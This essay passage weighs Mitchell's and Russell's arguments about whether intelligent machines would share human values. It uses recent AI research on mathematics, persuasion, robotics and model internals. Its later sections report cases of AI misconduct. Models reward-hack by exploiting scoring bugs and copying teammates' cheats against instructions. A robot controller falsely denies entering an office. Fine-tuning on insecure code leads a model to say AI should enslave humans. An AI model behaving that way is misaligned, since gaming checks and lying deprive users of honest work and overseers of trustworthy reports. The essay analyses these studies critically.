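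They think both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control is plausible if it refers to general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The premise about goals is plausible if it refers to instrumental intelligence, the skill at finding means to ends that Bostrom had in mind. If the meanings differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

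Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to reject that goal. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. But instrumental intelligence alone doesn't seem dangerous enough. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they have no information about anything outside the game.

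To become a threat, such a program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to take such a wide view should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, and it seems arbitrary to them to suppose that it never would.

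Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider all of these thoughts but would not accept them all. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't true. "Killing all humans has negative utility" is also false to a machine that cares only about winning at Go, provided that the killing doesn't make it lose any games. If the sentence instead means that killing people reduces the world's happiness, the machine can agree and still kill them.

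Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, also explained why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. But if a more powerful AI offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for switching, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise, the machine would rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

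This reasoning assumes that the machine already has a stable final goal, and Häggström admitted to "a bit of circularity" in that assumption. The reasoning would also fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubted that all three claims hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe, since a morality that demanded maximizing pleasure could require replacing humans with something that feels more of it.

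Häggström has the stronger argument about reflection, because an agent that can question its goal won't necessarily replace it with a kinder one. But his reply is a weaker objection to Mitchell than to Müller and Cannon. She expects a machine to absorb values while its goals are still forming, and his mechanism would then protect those values, whether good or bad. Müller and Cannon allow that they could be wrong. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI might cause catastrophic damage without being a general superintelligence, and Russell's warning depends on little more than that possibility.

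### Human minds and other possible minds

Emotions, values and intelligence occur together in people, but this may be an accident of their ancestry. Pinker used this idea to argue against fear of AI. He told Russell that natural selection joined intelligence to a drive for dominance in humans because their ancestors competed for mates and scarce resources, and that a machine people design need not have that drive. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who uses this argument can't simply assume that the machine will have sympathy or other reassuring human traits.

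Go is a small-scale example of a machine reaching a human ability by a different method. Russell pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through sequences of 40, 50 or more moves, while human players think about territory and reason backwards from what they want to achieve. AlphaGo still beats them. But Mitchell's claim is about general intelligence, so success at one board game can't refute it.

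*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that the example of humans can support either side. The only high intelligence anyone has observed evolved on Earth, so it may be a poor guide to other minds. But perhaps high intelligence can arise only through such evolution or a close imitation of it. The post also argues that many readers mistake Bostrom's claim about what is possible for one about what is likely. Almost all developers want machines that are compatible with people, and if these are not much harder to build than other kinds, most machines may turn out that way. Mitchell could defend this claim about likelihood more easily than her claim that general intelligence cannot exist without good values.

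Others have tried to refute the orthogonality thesis outright. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), Bennett argues from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Changing the basic computer that interprets AIXI's programs can make it behave arbitrarily well or badly. Bennett regards this computer as a kind of body and argues that every body favours some goals over others. Since intelligence also depends on the body, he concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

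Bennett's argument is a good objection to the idea that intelligence and goals are entirely unconnected. It is less effective against Bostrom, who claims only that nearly every combination of the two is possible. A designer who wanted an intelligent paperclip maker could look for a body suited to making paperclips. The argument also gives no reason to think that the goals that suit a machine's body would be good for people.

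*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) has a similar gap. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but needing to survive is not the same as caring about others. A machine that put its own survival first would be close to what Russell feared.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues instead that a machine could become intelligent in a purely digital environment. It concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies, since a consistent simulated world is hard to build. But even proof that intelligence needs a body would not be enough for Mitchell's argument, because in her account a machine gets its values from growing up among people, and a robot could have a body without growing up that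 way.

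## What AI systems since 2019 show about the dispute

When Mitchell wrote her op-ed, nearly every AI system did one narrow job, so neither side could observe how a machine with wide abilities behaved. Language models have made this possible. They have no bodies or childhoods, yet the same model can write software, argue about politics and prove theorems. None of them is the superintelligence that Russell warned about, but several claims in the dispute also apply to them.

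### Ability without a body or a childhood

Mathematics shows most clearly how far a machine can get without a human life. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of rapid gains at the limits of what models can do. One is AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Another is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are spread out. The formalization is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

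Mitchell could reply that a proof requires no knowledge of people. She thought general intelligence needed emotion partly because a person predicts others by simulating what they feel. Persuasion is a better test of that idea. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

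In another of the experiments, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

The AI systems don't seem to have won by understanding people more deeply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion depended mostly on how many checkable claims someone made, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Most of the effect faded within months. Even so, a machine that had never lived among people matched some of the world's best debaters at the same speed and length, and participants found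 it more empathetic than the canvassers. This is fairly close to what Harris had asked Mitchell about, a machine that predicts people without having been socialised.

These models may still have had a human upbringing of a kind, since they learn from an enormous amount of text by people who did have bodies and childhoods. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, gives this as the reason for expecting Claude to reason with human concepts. Mitchell's bet was that a machine would need to grow up in the human social and cultural world "in some sense", and a defender could say that this training counts. That would preserve her claim about culture but weaken her claim about bodies, since a model only reads about having one. It would also make the upbringing much less reassuring, because the text includes what people have written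 about cheating and cruelty.

### What models still find hard

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models on each question several times. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. But on average, they got every variant right on every try in only 86 per cent of the groups. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

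The researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores understate how reliable the models usually are. Only 16 of the 544 questions were about common sense and basic physics, so the exam tests visual perception and consistency better than the common sense Mitchell had in mind. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, is a closer test of that common sense. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, and Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent. Its makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

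Vision is a much bigger weakness when a task requires actively examining a picture, such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on such tasks, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

AI systems are just as uneven at handling objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five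 dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

This is roughly what one would expect from Mitchell's 2021 paper, in which she warned against assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that an AI system's inability to load a washing machine doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so for many goals in many environments. Because there are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against one another, no single scale can rank every mind. People aren't considered unintelligent because they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a high score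 on an IQ test doesn't show that a model is good at anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against critics who make too much of one silly mistake, but less well against Mitchell, because AI's mistakes cluster in seeing and handling things, where someone who thinks the body matters to intelligence would expect them. Still, the argument weakens the op-ed's reassurance. Mitchell showed that a machine wiser than any human could not be blind to the obvious. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with strange gaps, and such a machine could do a lot of damage without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

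### Models that know the rule and break it

In 2019, Russell could only argue in the abstract that a machine might know what people want and still not pursue it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported real examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers sometimes got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up. This is reward hacking, scoring well on a measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The models were aware that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when METR asked. METR concluded that the models understood users well enough but seemed misaligned with users' goals.

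The op-ed argued that a machine intelligent enough to do something terrible would also know better, and these models gave every outward sign of knowing better than to cheat. Someone on Mitchell's side might answer, perhaps rightly, that a model can say cheating is wrong without really understanding why.

The cheating can also be social. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code aimed at the faulty test, and every agent's instructions forbade this. Some agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, cheating depended heavily on what an agent had seen:

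| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it and nearly always rejected it | 34% |

These figures come from separate experiments, but Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with only the label changed, and far more agents copied it when it was labeled "accepted". Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

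Vaid compares this to how people follow others in a group, especially when the group approves. Agents could also see in the record a method that worked, which is probably why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped, though less once the system had accepted a cheat.

Mitchell's expectation that a machine's behavior would grow out of its society seems fairly accurate here, at least as a description. The agents had the same training and instructions throughout, and most of the difference in their behavior came from the other agents around them. Her conclusion that society would restrain machines does not follow, because in these experiments the group caused the agents to behave badly.

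One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, although other researchers, in a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival. If training does explain the difference, developers have to train models to show restraint, and models don't acquire it simply by getting better at writing code.

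Language models that control robots show both a failure to understand and a failure to care. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but with the robot they often misread their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, the sort of blunder Mitchell blames on a lack of common sense. Better perception would not have fixed another failure, in which Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) similarly found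 that models refused harmful requests far more often in text than when they controlled a robot.

### Values that shift together

An experiment on language models supports a version of Mitchell's central claim, that the parts of a mind are hard to separate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model sometimes produced statements that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

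The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code, but its wider behaviour did not change, so the code itself was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, and applied it elsewhere.

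In Mitchell's favor, this is good evidence that a language model's values are connected, and that engineers can't always adjust one without disturbing others. But Russell and Bostrom could cite the same result. A small amount of training made a helpful model hostile, and it could still converse coherently, so its intelligence had not kept its values decent. Mitchell's argument depends on a connection between values and abilities, and the result showed far more connection among the values themselves.

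Seeing an example of cheating during a task affects agents less than training does. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. The group changed the agents' behaviour for a while but did not give them the lasting values that a childhood might.

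Developers try to give models lasting values. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour may not always match it. In practice, a company describes a character at length, trains a model towards it, and then tests how closely the model matches it. This fits neither Russell's picture of a fixed objective pursued to the letter nor Mitchell's view that goals can't easily be inserted.

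### How a language model adds

Mitchell borrowed Hofstadter's suggestion that a thinking computer might be no faster at sums than a person, because it couldn't access its own circuits. In March 2025, Anthropic published research that traced Claude's internal workings and found that it uses parallel paths for mental arithmetic, as the news summary *Language model mysteries revealed* also reported. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer's rough size, and the other works out its exact last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95.

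When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. It had apparently learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but learned to do them by some other method that it couldn't report. Hofstadter's guess holds up well here, since the chips running Claude perform vast numbers of exact calculations every second, yet Claude cannot simply read off the result of one.

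The conclusion Mitchell drew from the guess has held up less well. A language model can write a short program, run it and use the answer. In Artificial Analysis' test, the models controlled the robot by writing and running code, and GPT-6.2 Astra used the robot's fingers to add numbers correctly on a toy abacus in all ten scenes. In the persuasion experiments, AI owed its lead to producing fluent arguments far faster than anyone can type, which is more or less the mix of flexibility and speed that Mitchell doubted.

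### Mitchell's forecast and Hofstadter's change of mind

Only seven years have passed since Mitchell predicted that generally intelligent AI was many decades or even centuries away. AI systems still cannot reliably load a dishwasher, so they don't yet cover the range of tasks that people handle, and her forecast still stands on a strict definition of general intelligence.

Her reasons for it have held up less well. She guessed that researchers would first have to understand their own minds. Instead, they have built systems that help make progress on famous problems in mathematics and out-argue champion debaters, without an agreed theory of how people do either.

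The rest of the forecast depends largely on progress in the physical world, where optimists have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They also list what general-purpose models did with robots in the past year, including planning a rover's route on Mars and beating specialised systems at handling objects. The wait could still be some decades if the gaps in vision and dexterity are slow to close, but a forecast of centuries is now very hard to defend.

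Hofstadter had made a similar mistake much earlier. He assumed, as Mitchell did in 2019, that an impressive ability must come with the rest of a mind. The list near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that contains his speculation about adding also predicts that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because he thought any program that good would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997, and Hofstadter later admitted that he had been "dead wrong".

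Language models shook Hofstadter much more. He had long thought that machines could in principle be as intelligent as people, but that this would take something about as complex as a brain and was too far off to worry about. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never expected anything like deep thought from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, without the loops he considered essential to a mind. In *The Atlantic* that summer, he still complained that GPT-4's imitation of his writing was nothing like him. But he told the interviewer that machines might soon leave human intelligence far behind. He said it wasn't clear that they would destroy humanity, but that it was conceivable.
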